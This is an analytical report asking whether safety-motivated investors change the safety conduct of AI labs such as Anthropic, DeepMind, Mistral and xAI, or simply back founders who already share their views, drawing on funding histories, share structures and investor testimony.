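# Do Investors Shape the Safety Conduct of AI Labs, or Choose Labs That Already Share Their Views?

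## The question, the labs and their backers

AI labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that train large general-purpose AI models. Training costs far more than most founders can afford, so labs sell shares to outside investors. Some of these are safety-motivated investors, meaning they give reducing AI risk as a reason for investing. A growth-focused investor is one whose stated aim is financial return, whatever they privately believe about risk.

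DeepMind and Anthropic are the usual examples of labs that took early money from people worried about AI. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and its shareholders came to include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Elon Musk. Tallinn hoped to crowd out less careful investors, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Shen (2017) attributed Musk's investment to fear of dangerous AI rather than hope of profit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in May of that year Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million, led by Tallinn. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy funds work on AI risk; the Center for Emerging Risk Research; the investor James McClave; and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

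xAI and Mistral AI began differently. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the following May, as Fortune (2024) reported, investors including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital put in $6 billion to bring its first products to market and speed up research. Mistral, in Paris, raised €105 million in June 2023, four weeks after its founding. The venture firm Lightspeed led that round, and Lightspeed's *Building With Mistral* (2023) explains the bet by the founders' talent, their open-source plans and the chance of a European champion. AI risk is not among the reasons.

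If labs of these two kinds treat risk differently, their investors may have caused the difference, or careful investors may have picked founders who were already careful. Adekoya (2025), a literature review of four American venture capital firms, comes close to the first explanation. Adekoya collected the firms' deals, board seats and public statements, and concludes that venture funding significantly shapes priorities in AI, while conceding that the case for profit outweighing safety rests on public statements and lobbying rather than internal data. Better data of the same sort would not help much, because careful investors would be found with careful labs under either explanation, and such a survey does not compare a lab with the same lab under different investors.

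A lab's safety conduct could match its investors' views for two reasons. One is influence, where the lab acts differently because of who its investors are. The other is selection, where investors and founders with similar views find each other, and the lab would have acted the same with other investors.

### Rounds, shares and votes

A young company raises money in rounds, selling new shares at a price that a lead investor usually negotiates and the other buyers accept. The small first round is called the seed, and later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. Investors express the price as a valuation of the whole company. A "post-money" valuation includes the cash just raised, so the new investors' stake is that cash divided by the valuation. Anthropic (2026) lists a Series H of $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so the buyers together got about 6.7% of the company.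 Everyone else's stake shrank in proportion, and a holder of 10% who bought nothing in the round ended up with about 9.3%. After several such rounds an early backer may own very little, so it has to use its votes to influence a lab early on, unless the effects are written into the lab's charter.

Control rights are the legal powers that come with an investment. Shares may not carry votes, but shareholders who have votes use them mainly to elect directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. A large investor may also negotiate a board seat, which gives it one vote among the directors, or an observer's seat, which lets its representative attend meetings and read the board's papers without voting. A veto requires the company to get the investor's consent before certain steps, such as selling itself or issuing shares that rank ahead of the investor's.

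The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to its control over a lab. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, held 4.49 million of DeepMind's 16.41 million shares, or 27%, according to company records in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. That was more than any single founder held and slightly less than the three founders' combined 31%. Elon Musk held 3%. Luke Nosek, a Founders Fund partner, sat on DeepMind's board, but a DeepMind spokesperson said the founders always had a majority on it.

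Anthropic has pulled ownership and votes much further apart. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out several classes of stock:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, have the same claim on profits and no vote except where the law requires one.
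- A single Class F share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits.
- Class T shares let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elect a majority of the board.

In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) reads the final prospectus as showing that Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering. Their shares are Class N. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. In that vote, the founders' one share can outvote all Class A holders combined.

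Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but unaffiliated buyers of those shares generally can, because the shares convert to Class A when sold to them. Amazon also holds part of its position in notes. It invested in 2023 and 2024 through these notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives those prices as about $2.09 and $5.05, against an offer price of $83, and estimates that converting every note would raise Amazon's stake to 23.8%.

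An investor without votes can still attach conditions to its money. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as deliveries of its chips passed set milestones. A revenue target gives a lab a reason to sell more and sell sooner, which bears on safety if the product is a new model. Zinner cautions that the existence of such contract rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

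Investors can also use voice, which means trying to persuade a lab's leaders, with or without control rights. Tallinn, for example, took no seat on Anthropic's board and instead argued that a safety researcher he trusted should have one. Voice can fail even when the investor offers a lot of money. Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley before he would invest, but the founders persuaded him to fund it in London.

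### The labs and their money

The table lists the early backers of five labs and the larger funding that came later. It includes OpenAI for comparison because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and took its largest early sums from Microsoft.

| Lab | Early backers | Later large backers or owner |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Thiel and Founders Fund (from 2010); Musk and Tallinn (before 2014) | Google, which bought the company (January 2014) |
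| OpenAI | Musk, Reid Hoffman and others, through a nonprofit (2015) | Microsoft (from 2019) |
| Anthropic | Tallinn, Moskovitz, McClave, Schmidt, Center for Emerging Risk Research (May 2021); Sam Bankman-Fried (2022) | Google and Amazon (from 2023); public shareholders (November 2026) |
| Mistral AI | Lightspeed, Schmidt, Xavier Niel, the French state bank Bpifrance (June 2023) | Andreessen Horowitz (December 2023); ASML (2025); Samsung (September 2026) |
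| xAI | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, Valor, Vy Capital, Kingdom Holding (May 2024) | SpaceX, which bought the company (February 2026) |

xAI had raised money before its Series B round of May 2024, but that round was its first very large outside investment. Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since bought xAI, in a deal that Gerut (2026) described as massive and unconventional in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic followed in November with $93.5 billion of Class A stock, and seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, received a further $26 billion of Class N stock. Mistral is still private. Its latest round raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Much of the labs' later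 money has come from large technology companies and ordinary stock market investors, whatever set their first backers apart.

DeepMind was only partly a safety-backed lab, because Thiel, its largest outside shareholder, acted at least partly for investment reasons. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, he liked the investment in 2010 partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he would put in no more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Anyone who sorts labs into safety-backed and growth-backed groups therefore has to decide where to put DeepMind.

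Several backers also appear on both sides. Schmidt, who joined Anthropic's first round, was in Mistral's seed round two years later, Fortune (2023) reported. Andreessen Horowitz backed xAI, led Mistral's Series A and, with Sequoia, invested in Safe Superintelligence, whose declared mission is to build superintelligence safely. Musk bought into DeepMind because he was worried about AI and, by his own account, wanted to keep an eye on the field. He later founded xAI with largely conventional growth money. If an investor's identity determined how a lab behaves, labs that share an investor should be alike, but these labs differ, at least in what they declare about themselves.

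### What counts as safety conduct

Safety conduct is what a lab observably does about risk. A lab may or may not test a model for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results. It may hold a model back, forbid customers to use it for certain purposes, or adopt a written policy on when to stop, which it may then follow or quietly change. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but waited in order to deal with safety concerns. If so, the delay is safety conduct. Anthropic's legal purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and the private fears of founders and investors do not count as safety conduct, at least until they lead a lab to act.

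Even observable acts can be hard to score. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models (the numbers that make a trained model work), so anyone can run and alter them. Lightspeed praised this openness as a solution to "black box models" that might worry regulators and customers. Critics of open release point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Whether an investor who encourages open weights improves or damages a lab's conduct depends on which view one takes, and anyone who publishes safety ratings of labs has to settle such questions before giving a score.

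### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose, all the same, that every lab has a conduct score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more careful conduct. Each lab then has two possible scores. Y(1) is its conduct with safety-motivated money and Y(0) its conduct with other money. Let D be 1 for a lab whose first backers were mainly safety-motivated and 0 for any other lab, and let E stand for an average. The gap that an observer sees is the average Y(1) of the safety-backed labs minus the average Y(0) of the others. Adding and subtracting the safety-backed labs' average Y(0) splits it into two parts:

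E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]

= E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1]  (influence)

+ E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]  (selection)

Influence is how much better the safety-backed labs behave than they would have with other backers. Selection is how much better they would have behaved than the other labs even with the same kind of backers.

In a hypothetical example, the safety-backed labs have an average safety score of 60 and the others average 40, a gap of 20. If the safety-backed labs would have averaged 52 with other investors, influence accounts for 60 − 52 = 8 points of the gap and selection for 52 − 40 = 12. Both explanations are partly right in this case, but selection explains more of the gap.

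The split between influence and selection depends on the 52, the score the safety-backed labs would have had with other investors, which nobody can observe. Anthropic took Tallinn's money in the spring of 2021, and we can't see how it would have behaved if it had signed with a venture capital firm instead. The safety-backed labs' 60 and the other labs' 40 can in principle be measured, but they fit any value of the missing number. If it is 40, the whole gap of 20 is influence, and if it is 60, the whole gap is selection. It could even be 65, in which case influence is −5 and the safety-motivated money made those labs worse. Crediting the investors with the whole gap assumes that the safety-backed labs would otherwise have scored the same as the other labs, and so that there was no selection. This is the mistake in arguing from association alone, and measuring the 60 and the 40 more precisely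 doesn't fix it.

The missing number also depends on the replacement investor, meaning whoever would have supplied the money had the actual investor declined. That might have been a venture firm, a cloud company or another safety-motivated investor. In the last case, one person's decision to invest changed nothing, even if safety-motivated money as a whole changes a great deal. There might also have been no replacement, in which case the lab would not exist and has no Y(0).

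The formula's selection term covers more than like-minded people finding each other. It includes every difference between the two groups that would have remained with other investors. Mistral is French, younger than Anthropic and committed to open weights, and any of these might affect its score regardless of what its backers thought about risk. So someone who thinks that founders and competition decide what labs do, and that investors hardly matter, expects influence near zero but need not believe that founders and investors chose each other for their views.

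The influence term covers only the labs that received safety-motivated money. It does not measure how Mistral would have acted with Tallinn as its lead investor, which is perhaps more useful to know for an investor considering whether to back a careless lab in order to reform it. The formula also assumes that each lab's conduct is independent of who funds its rivals, which is doubtful because every lab watches the others' releases. Each average covers only a handful of labs, so one unusual founder could move it by several points.

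### Who chooses whom

Selection matches particular investors with particular kinds of company, a pattern economists call sorting. Investors can cause it by choosing which founders to back. Lightspeed wrote that Mistral's founders shared "a common set of values" and described its own long record of backing open-source companies, so it picked a team whose plans it already liked. It chose Mistral for its openness rather than its approach to safety.

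Founders with more than one offer can also choose which investors to accept, which is called founder-side selection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of the first round that the company was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission". He could have said this whether the founders had picked sympathetic backers or the backers had picked them. Selection in xAI's round seems to have been based on ties to Elon Musk. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024) counted among the investors many of Musk's "most loyal backers", who had helped to pay for his $44 billion purchase of Twitter.

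Some of the matching happens before anyone makes an offer. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg took Demis Hassabis, now its chief executive, to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machine intelligence to transform the world. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who introduced them to Thiel, according to another *Book Review* of Mallaby's history. An investor who attends such a conference will mostly hear from founders who attend it too, so investors are matched with like-minded founders without anybody screening for views on safety.

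Whether founders choose investors or investors choose founders makes a practical difference. If founders choose, and the careful ones could have raised the money elsewhere, removing every safety-motivated investor would leave the labs much as they are. If investors choose, founders whose views no investor shares may go without money, so investors help decide which labs exist without changing how any of them behaves. That gives investors power over the industry, but influence, as defined here, requires an investor to change what a given lab does. An investor can do that with a vote, a condition on payment or an argument. An investor can also influence a lab without acting, if its founders guess what investors in the next round will want and adjust accordingly.

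An investor's motives don't determine whether its influence makes a lab safer. A safety-motivated investor may improve a lab's reputation, helping it hire, grow and compete sooner, and Tallinn worried that backing Anthropic meant backing "proliferation". A growth-focused investor may press for more testing because large corporate customers dislike unreliable products. The formula also compares one kind of investor only with another, not with the absence of investor pressure. An influence of 8 could mean that safety-motivated investors raised a lab's score from 52 to 60, or that they left the lab alone but kept out investors who would have lowered its score from 60 to 52.

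## The case that investors back founders who already agree with them

One argument that selection explains the gap is that the founders of DeepMind and Anthropic may have worried about dangerous AI before they had any investors. If so, their investors did not cause that concern. Another is that founders with a strong reputation can raise money from many people, so they can turn away anyone who wants to change their plans. An investor who shares their views then buys a stake in what they were going to do anyway. On this account, Anthropic would have turned out the same if it had raised $124 million from venture firms instead of in the round that Tallinn led.

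### Founders who worried first

In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, told Yascha Mounk that the company's two scientific founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on AI safety. They started the company in 2010. Tallinn told the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu in April 2026 that he had known Hassabis since about 2011. He did not invest in DeepMind's first round, but his fund bought shares in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn may have influenced DeepMind later, but he did not introduce its founders to AI safety.

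Nor, apparently, did Peter Thiel, who feared that AI would come too slowly. Hassabis won him over by talking about chess. According to Business Insider, which took the story from The New York Times, Hassabis knew that Thiel loved the game, spent a year preparing to meet him at a party in Thiel's house, and talked there about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

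DeepMind is hard to count as a safety-funded lab, because its founders were worried about AI while their largest backer mostly wasn't. This partly supports the selection explanation, since the founders' worry did not depend on the money. But that explanation also requires investors and founders with similar views to find each other. In DeepMind's first round, a founder who needed money found an investor who liked chess and contrarian bets, and their views didn't match, at least on safety.

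Anthropic fits this pattern much better. Its founders had worked together at OpenAI, and people familiar with the matter told Semafor that they left partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Tallinn already knew Dario Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded to study AI risk. Tallinn had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met Amodei regularly there, though he never put money into OpenAI. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately. The founders held their views before they met Tallinn, and he invested after they had started the company.

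Even a hostile account of Anthropic's founders supports the view that they formed their priorities before Tallinn invested. Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, argued in 2025 that Amodei and his colleagues had never put safety first. By Ellen's account, they pushed at OpenAI to make language models bigger as fast as possible, Amodei wanted all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, and they left for control as well as for safety. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 rejected much of this as wrong and one-sided. But if Ellen is right, the founders brought their desire to build bigger models with them from OpenAI, just as their admirers say they brought their caution.

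It is hard to base this case on founders' early concern about safety, because nearly all of them expressed it. Mallaby pointed out to Mounk that the first talks between Musk and Sam Altman about founding OpenAI were all about being safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders then said the same about OpenAI. Musk had been saying he was terrified of AI since 2012, long before he started xAI. If every founder professes concern, that concern can't explain why their labs behave differently. For selection to explain the difference, founders must differ in something harder to see, such as how much revenue they would give up to delay a risky model.

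Founders also have a reason to sound worried. Tallinn told Hsu that lab leaders who acknowledge the danger have more legitimacy with their staff, who are clever enough to see it themselves, and that dismissive leaders find it harder to hire. He cited the billions that Mark Zuckerberg spent on recruiting AI researchers as some evidence of this. Tallinn is confident that many of the leaders mean what they say. Still, an investor who picks founders by their stated views may end up with the ones who talk best about risk, and their labs may behave no better than others.

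The dates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because some investors were donors first. When Tallinn took up AI risk around 2009, he spent his time almost entirely on supporting the few small groups then working on it. He met Amodei through MIRI, which was central to that small field. If donors funded some of the places where future founders picked up their ideas, their money may have shaped the labs before the labs existed. That would not be influence in this report's sense, since founders who had absorbed the ideas would have taken them to any investor. But for a rich person who wants to make AI companies more careful, funding such places might achieve more than anything a shareholder can do.

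### Tallinn on his own money

Tallinn has explained his investments several times since 2023, and the explanations don't all point the same way.

Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, told Semafor in April 2023 that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", and that this plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published an open letter asking labs to pause new research for six months. Anthropic did not sign it, and its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he was no longer sure that it, or anyone, should be doing the work. Anthropic had therefore declined a public request that its lead investor supported, though not necessarily in his role as a shareholder.

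A year later, in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* (2024), Hsu asked Tallinn whether he ever went to Anthropic's offices and yelled at Amodei to stop. Tallinn said he didn't try, because it wouldn't work. He said he invested in AI companies to have a voice in them and to displace investors who do not care. His main constraint was to avoid speeding the companies up, so he always stayed a small investor.

It is hard for Tallinn to displace careless investors while staying a small investor himself. In a round of fixed size, each dollar he invests replaces a dollar from someone else, so he can displace careless investors without giving the company more money or accelerating its work. But his 1% of DeepMind kept out at most 1% worth of careless shareholders. Most of his influence there would have to come from his voice in the company, which may have been greater than his shares suggest, because the biography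 for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2020) describes him as a former "investor director" of DeepMind. At Anthropic he led the first round, which is hard to square with always being a small investor, even if his holding later shrank.

Tallinn gave his fullest account in 2025, in a written reply to Ellen. He denied that Anthropic would have struggled without him and Moskovitz. He wrote that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative scenarios he could imagine, venture firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He said it could have raised as much, perhaps at a better valuation. As he understood it, the founders simply did not want the venture investors' profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy.

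He also described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well. This policy does not depend on Anthropic listening to him. If investors only choose labs that already agree with them and do not influence those labs, funding safety work may be his best remaining reason to own the shares, since it would be the only way they do good. In 2025 he still could not spend most of the money because shares in private companies were hard to sell, and he conceded that the policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon.

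When Tallinn spoke to Hsu in April 2026, Anthropic had just held back its new model Claude Mythos from general release. Tallinn welcomed this as an example of a company resisting the pressure to publish everything as quickly as possible. He said he had not directly played a part in the decision, explaining that Anthropic's board had grown, each stakeholder now had less of a voice, and events moved too fast for someone who lived elsewhere to follow. He had chosen not to take a board seat because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He said that if a company doesn't want to do something, "I don't think I can make them to do a thing".

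This is useful evidence for selection, because the delay of Mythos is a very clear example of safety conduct, and Anthropic's first lead investor had no direct hand in it. It is weaker evidence about 2021. Tallinn's influence has faded as the board grew, so it must once have been greater, and his remark about compulsion doesn't rule out persuasion. The director he had argued for in 2021, Luke Muehlhauser, did join the board and stayed until 2024. Muehlhauser had once run MIRI and worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Moskovitz funds, so Anthropic's founders would have known of him without Tallinn. It is quite possible that they wanted him anyway, but they might have given the seat to somebody from a venture firm if one had led the round.

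Tallinn's own interests also make his testimony harder to rely on. Saying "they would have raised the money anyway" defends him against critics who accuse him of helping to start another dangerous race, and saying "I kept out people who don't care" gives him credit. He may sincerely believe both claims, and there is no sign that he doesn't, but neither he nor anyone else has seen what Anthropic would have been like if venture firms had funded it.

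### Replaceable money and replaceable investors

The selection case requires that Anthropic would have behaved the same way with other investors, which Tallinn's testimony doesn't establish. If Anthropic could have raised the same $124 million elsewhere, it would still have existed, with as many chips and researchers. But the replacement investor might have wanted a board seat, pressed for a product sooner, or merely asked about revenue every month until the founders gave it more attention.

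As defined earlier, Y(1) is a lab's conduct with safety-motivated money and Y(0) is its conduct with other money. Anthropic has a Y(0) because Tallinn was replaceable, meaning the lab would have existed without him. Selection is a much stronger claim, that the lab's conduct would have been the same with either kind of money, or Y(0) = Y(1).

The displacement argument requires investors to have influence. The safety benefit of keeping out a careless investor is Y(1) − Y(0), the same quantity that measures an investor's influence. If Anthropic would have behaved the same with a careless investor in his place, Tallinn displaced someone harmless. So he can't justify investing by displacement and also hold that investors make no difference. He could argue that careless investors have influence while careful ones have none. This is more plausible than it sounds, because competition already pushes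 labs toward faster growth, which helps investors who want growth and hinders those who want delay. In that case safety-motivated investors do good by taking the place of careless ones, but some investors still influence labs.

Whom Tallinn displaced also matters. If the founders were keen to avoid venture capital and Tallinn had refused to invest, they might have asked Moskovitz for a larger cheque, or turned to other wealthy people worried about AI, before approaching a venture firm. Tallinn would then have displaced investors who also cared about safety. He guessed that venture firms would have stepped in. That fits with the founders' dislike of the profit motive only if they would have set that dislike aside once they ran out of sympathetic investors.

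The preference may also have been expensive. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing writer on AI risk whom Anthropic invited to invest, recalled that the first round valued the company at $1 billion. If that figure included the new cash, investors got 12.4% of the company for their $124 million. If venture firms would have accepted a valuation of $1.25 billion, a number chosen only for illustration, the same cash would have bought 9.9%, and the founders and other existing holders would have kept another 2.5% of Anthropic. If the founders gave up that much to avoid venture firms, they probably thought taking the firms' money could do harm.

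Founders who avoid certain investors to protect their strategy must believe that investors can influence it, so founder-side selection is also evidence for influence. In a leaked memo to staff about raising money from Gulf states, Amodei wrote that the implicit promise of joining future rounds gives investors some soft power, which makes their demands harder to resist. His answer was to take what money Anthropic could get without conditions and refuse any conditions that came. He evidently thought that investors had influence and that a determined founder could limit it.

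A defender of selection could reasonably reply that founders might avoid a pushy investor just to save themselves the trouble of saying no. With a venture firm on the board, they would have behaved just as carefully, but their meetings would have been longer and more unpleasant. The founders may also have overestimated the influence investors would have, since new founders have little experience of how investors behave. Their choice therefore shows that they expected influence, and perhaps that they were willing to give something up to avoid it, but only their conduct under the other investors could show whether they were right.

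The claim that money was easy to replace fits some labs better than others. Anthropic raised its first round in 2021, after GPT-3 had shown what large language models could do. Ellen had argued that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, but accepted Tallinn's reply that venture interest was probably already strong enough to supply a few hundred million dollars. DeepMind had no such investor interest in 2010. Hassabis spent a year preparing to talk to one investor about chess, so he was not choosing freely among offers. The *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that DeepMind had adequate funding at the start but grew short of money over the following years, which led to the sale to Google. Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising, and he joined Google without enthusiasm. When money is that scarce, investors can decide whether a lab exists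 and, if they stop funding it, can help decide who owns it.

### What a sympathetic investor's name is worth

Dai declined Anthropic's invitation because he did not want to signal that another AI lab was a good idea, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. He had formed his view of Amodei from a private document Amodei had written about scaling up AI. Anthropic had invited a number of people from the same circles, and Dai suspected it wanted their implicit endorsement more than their money.

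Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted investors who would hold it to account. But the offer was for shares in a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools several people's money and appears as one shareholder. Its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI risk, would have cast the votes for everyone in it. Such vehicles are common among start-ups, as Anthropic told him and he accepted, although some pass the votes through to their investors. This is only one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, Anthropic was recruiting sympathetic investors in a way that gave many of them no control rights. That roughly fits the selection account, in which founders pick investors who agree with them and continue to run the company themselves.

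Someone later asked Dai for proof that his reason had been risk and not doubts about the return. The earliest public mention he could point to was a comment from 2023, two years after the event. He said it had seemed impolite to discuss a private document sooner. He has since said he does not regret the decision, even though the shares would have made him rich, because he finds it hard to give money away with any confidence that it won't do more harm than good.

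An investor's endorsement could matter even if the money didn't. Ellen's broader complaint is that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all voiced fears about AI, used those fears to raise money and recruit engineers, and later came to depend on a large technology company. Sympathetic investors lend credibility at the start, when a lab has little else to show. Others who shared Dai's doubts added that much of Anthropic's early talent joined because people in AI safety seemed to approve of it. They thought this made early investors much harder to replace than late ones, and that shareholders who criticise a company in public risk losing their place in its next funding round.

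Tallinn replied that the point about signalling had given him pause at the time, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI before investing. He thought it plausible that pointing to like-minded investors had helped Anthropic make its first hires, but he wasn't sure. It wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest. In response to the charge that his investments might have encouraged more dangerous work than his grants could offset, he said that it is often unclear whether an action in this field does good or harm on balance.

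This dispute also bears on selection, though neither side dwelt on that. If Tallinn's name attracted researchers who would otherwise have stayed away, then Anthropic's investors changed who worked there, and staff test models, write policies and sometimes threaten to leave. That would be influence even if Tallinn never asked for anything. Its direction is unclear, because careful researchers may make a lab more careful but certainly make it more capable, which Ellen considers the main harm. The selection account could still hold if the same people would have joined anyway because they trusted Amodei. That seems likely for the first dozen or so, since some of them had worked with him for years at OpenAI. It is less obvious for strangers, who could see the list of investors but not the private documents.

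Tallinn also admitted that his replaceability looks different if everyone like him follows the same policy. Moskovitz or somebody else may take his place if he alone declines, but if everybody who worries about AI declines, the founders have no sympathetic investor left and lose both the money they preferred and the endorsement. Dai doubted the reasoning behind this concession. He thought people differ so much in their values and attitudes to risk that you can infer little from one person's decision about what others will do. He had declined for more ordinary reasons, including not wanting to become biased in Anthropic's favour.

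*Open Global Investment*, a discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to govern advanced AI through companies open to investors worldwide, reports another objection from Dai, that such a system pays lab leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom responds that nobody currently taxes people for increasing that risk, that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the rules they were given, and that praise and blame are better suited to the purpose. If Dai is right, large profits from a safety-minded lab attract founders and investors to the next lab, whether or not they share the first lab's caution. An investor could therefore influence which companies are founded later without changing the conduct of the company it funded.

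### How growth-focused investors choose

Selection should also apply to growth-focused investors, but their published reasons for investing do not suggest that they deliberately seek founders who are relaxed about risk or avoid anxious ones. Lightspeed did not mention AI risk in its case for Mistral, and Thiel stopped funding DeepMind because of its price and popularity. A founder's declared caution did not deter Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, which backed Safe Superintelligence as well as xAI.

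Tallinn has offered an explanation for this. Outside AI, he could hardly think of a start-up that anyone had feared would do more harm than good. Venture investors therefore come to AI strongly assuming that new companies benefit the world, and they would find it harder to raise money themselves if they began to doubt this. On this view, investors rarely ask whether a company could do more harm than good, so they aren't rejecting careful founders but failing to tell them apart from the others.

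Labs backed by safety-motivated investors can score higher on safety than other labs even if no investor influences a lab and only the safety-motivated investors select for safety. Suppose there are ten labs, four with careful founders who would score 60 under any investor and six with careless founders who would score 40 under any investor. Safety-motivated investors back two of the careful ones. Growth-focused investors back the other eight without considering safety, and those eight average (2 × 60 + 6 × 40) ÷ 8 = 45, which is 15 points lower than the safety-backed labs. It would be a mistake to blame the whole gap on venture capital or to conclude from it that venture firms seek out reckless founders.

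The deals investors refuse are better evidence of how they choose than the reasons they give for deals they have made, because a firm that has just bought shares has a reason to flatter the company. But investors seldom announce refusals. The venture firm 1789 Capital, which Donald Trump Jr. joined as a partner in 2024, reportedly decided not to invest in Anthropic because of Anthropic's policy stance. If the report is right, at least one investor outside the AI safety world screened a lab by its views. However, a policy stance is different from safety conduct, and an investor might object to a company's support for regulation, which is close to safety, or to its politics more generally, which may have nothing to do with safety.

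Dai doubted that Anthropic would be careful enough, and 1789 Capital disliked the company's politics or policies. Both stayed out, and Anthropic went on raising money without them. When the investors with the strongest objections decline to buy, a lab is left with shareholders who can mostly accept what it does, and outsiders will seldom see them quarrel with its managers. This may mean only that the investors likely to start a quarrel never bought shares, but it will look like proof that investors have no influence.

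## The case that investors change what labs do

Investors may press a lab's managers in private even if they never quarrel with them in public. Outsiders can see a good deal of this private pressure at OpenAI because Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against the company and Microsoft brought years of emails, texts and notes into court.

### How an investor could change a lab

An owner with all the votes, as Google has been at DeepMind since 2014, can give orders. A minority investor is more likely to have a veto, which lets it block managers' plans but not impose its own. A veto usually leads to a bargain, in which managers offer the investor something for its consent. Evidence of this influence would be a consent clause in a contract, followed by a difference between the plan the managers first proposed and the one the investor approved.

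Investors can also promise money and pay it in stages, with each payment depending on a target or a date. This leaves the best evidence, because the parties have to write the conditions down. If a lab had shown no interest in something and then rushes to do it before the deadline, the condition probably mattered. If the work was well under way when the parties signed, the condition may only record what the managers already planned to do.

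Influence that comes from a lab's dependence on an investor's computing power is harder to detect. A lab cannot train models without chips, so an investor that supplies them can make its managers cautious without threatening anything. One could look for exclusive supply contracts, and check whether the lab moves chips from safety research to a product that the investor also sells when chips run short.

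The only record of an investor persuading a manager is their correspondence, and a manager who replies "good idea" may have had the idea already. Showing that the investor changed the manager's mind requires evidence of what the manager thought both before and after the conversation.

When founders adjust in advance to what they expect the next investor to want, the investor doesn't need to make a demand, so there may be none on record. Evidence of this influence would be an internal memo about what investors are likely to want, or a public statement that attributes a change to investors' needs. This kind of influence is the easiest to confuse with selection, because a founder who guesses what investors want behaves just like one who wants the same thing.

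### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then still a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". The grant is the clearest attempt on record to buy influence over a lab's approach to safety, although it was not an ordinary investment, because Open Philanthropy bought no shares. Open Philanthropy said in advance that it would judge the partnership by whether it had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

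OpenAI's leaders already wanted much of what Open Philanthropy wanted. They had contacted Open Philanthropy first to ask about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy thought them "highly value-aligned with us". Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This is a clear case of sorting. The two organisations had once disagreed about whether spreading AI widely would make it safer, but OpenAI had moved towards the funder's more cautious view before the grant. The money therefore did not cause that change, although the friendships might have.

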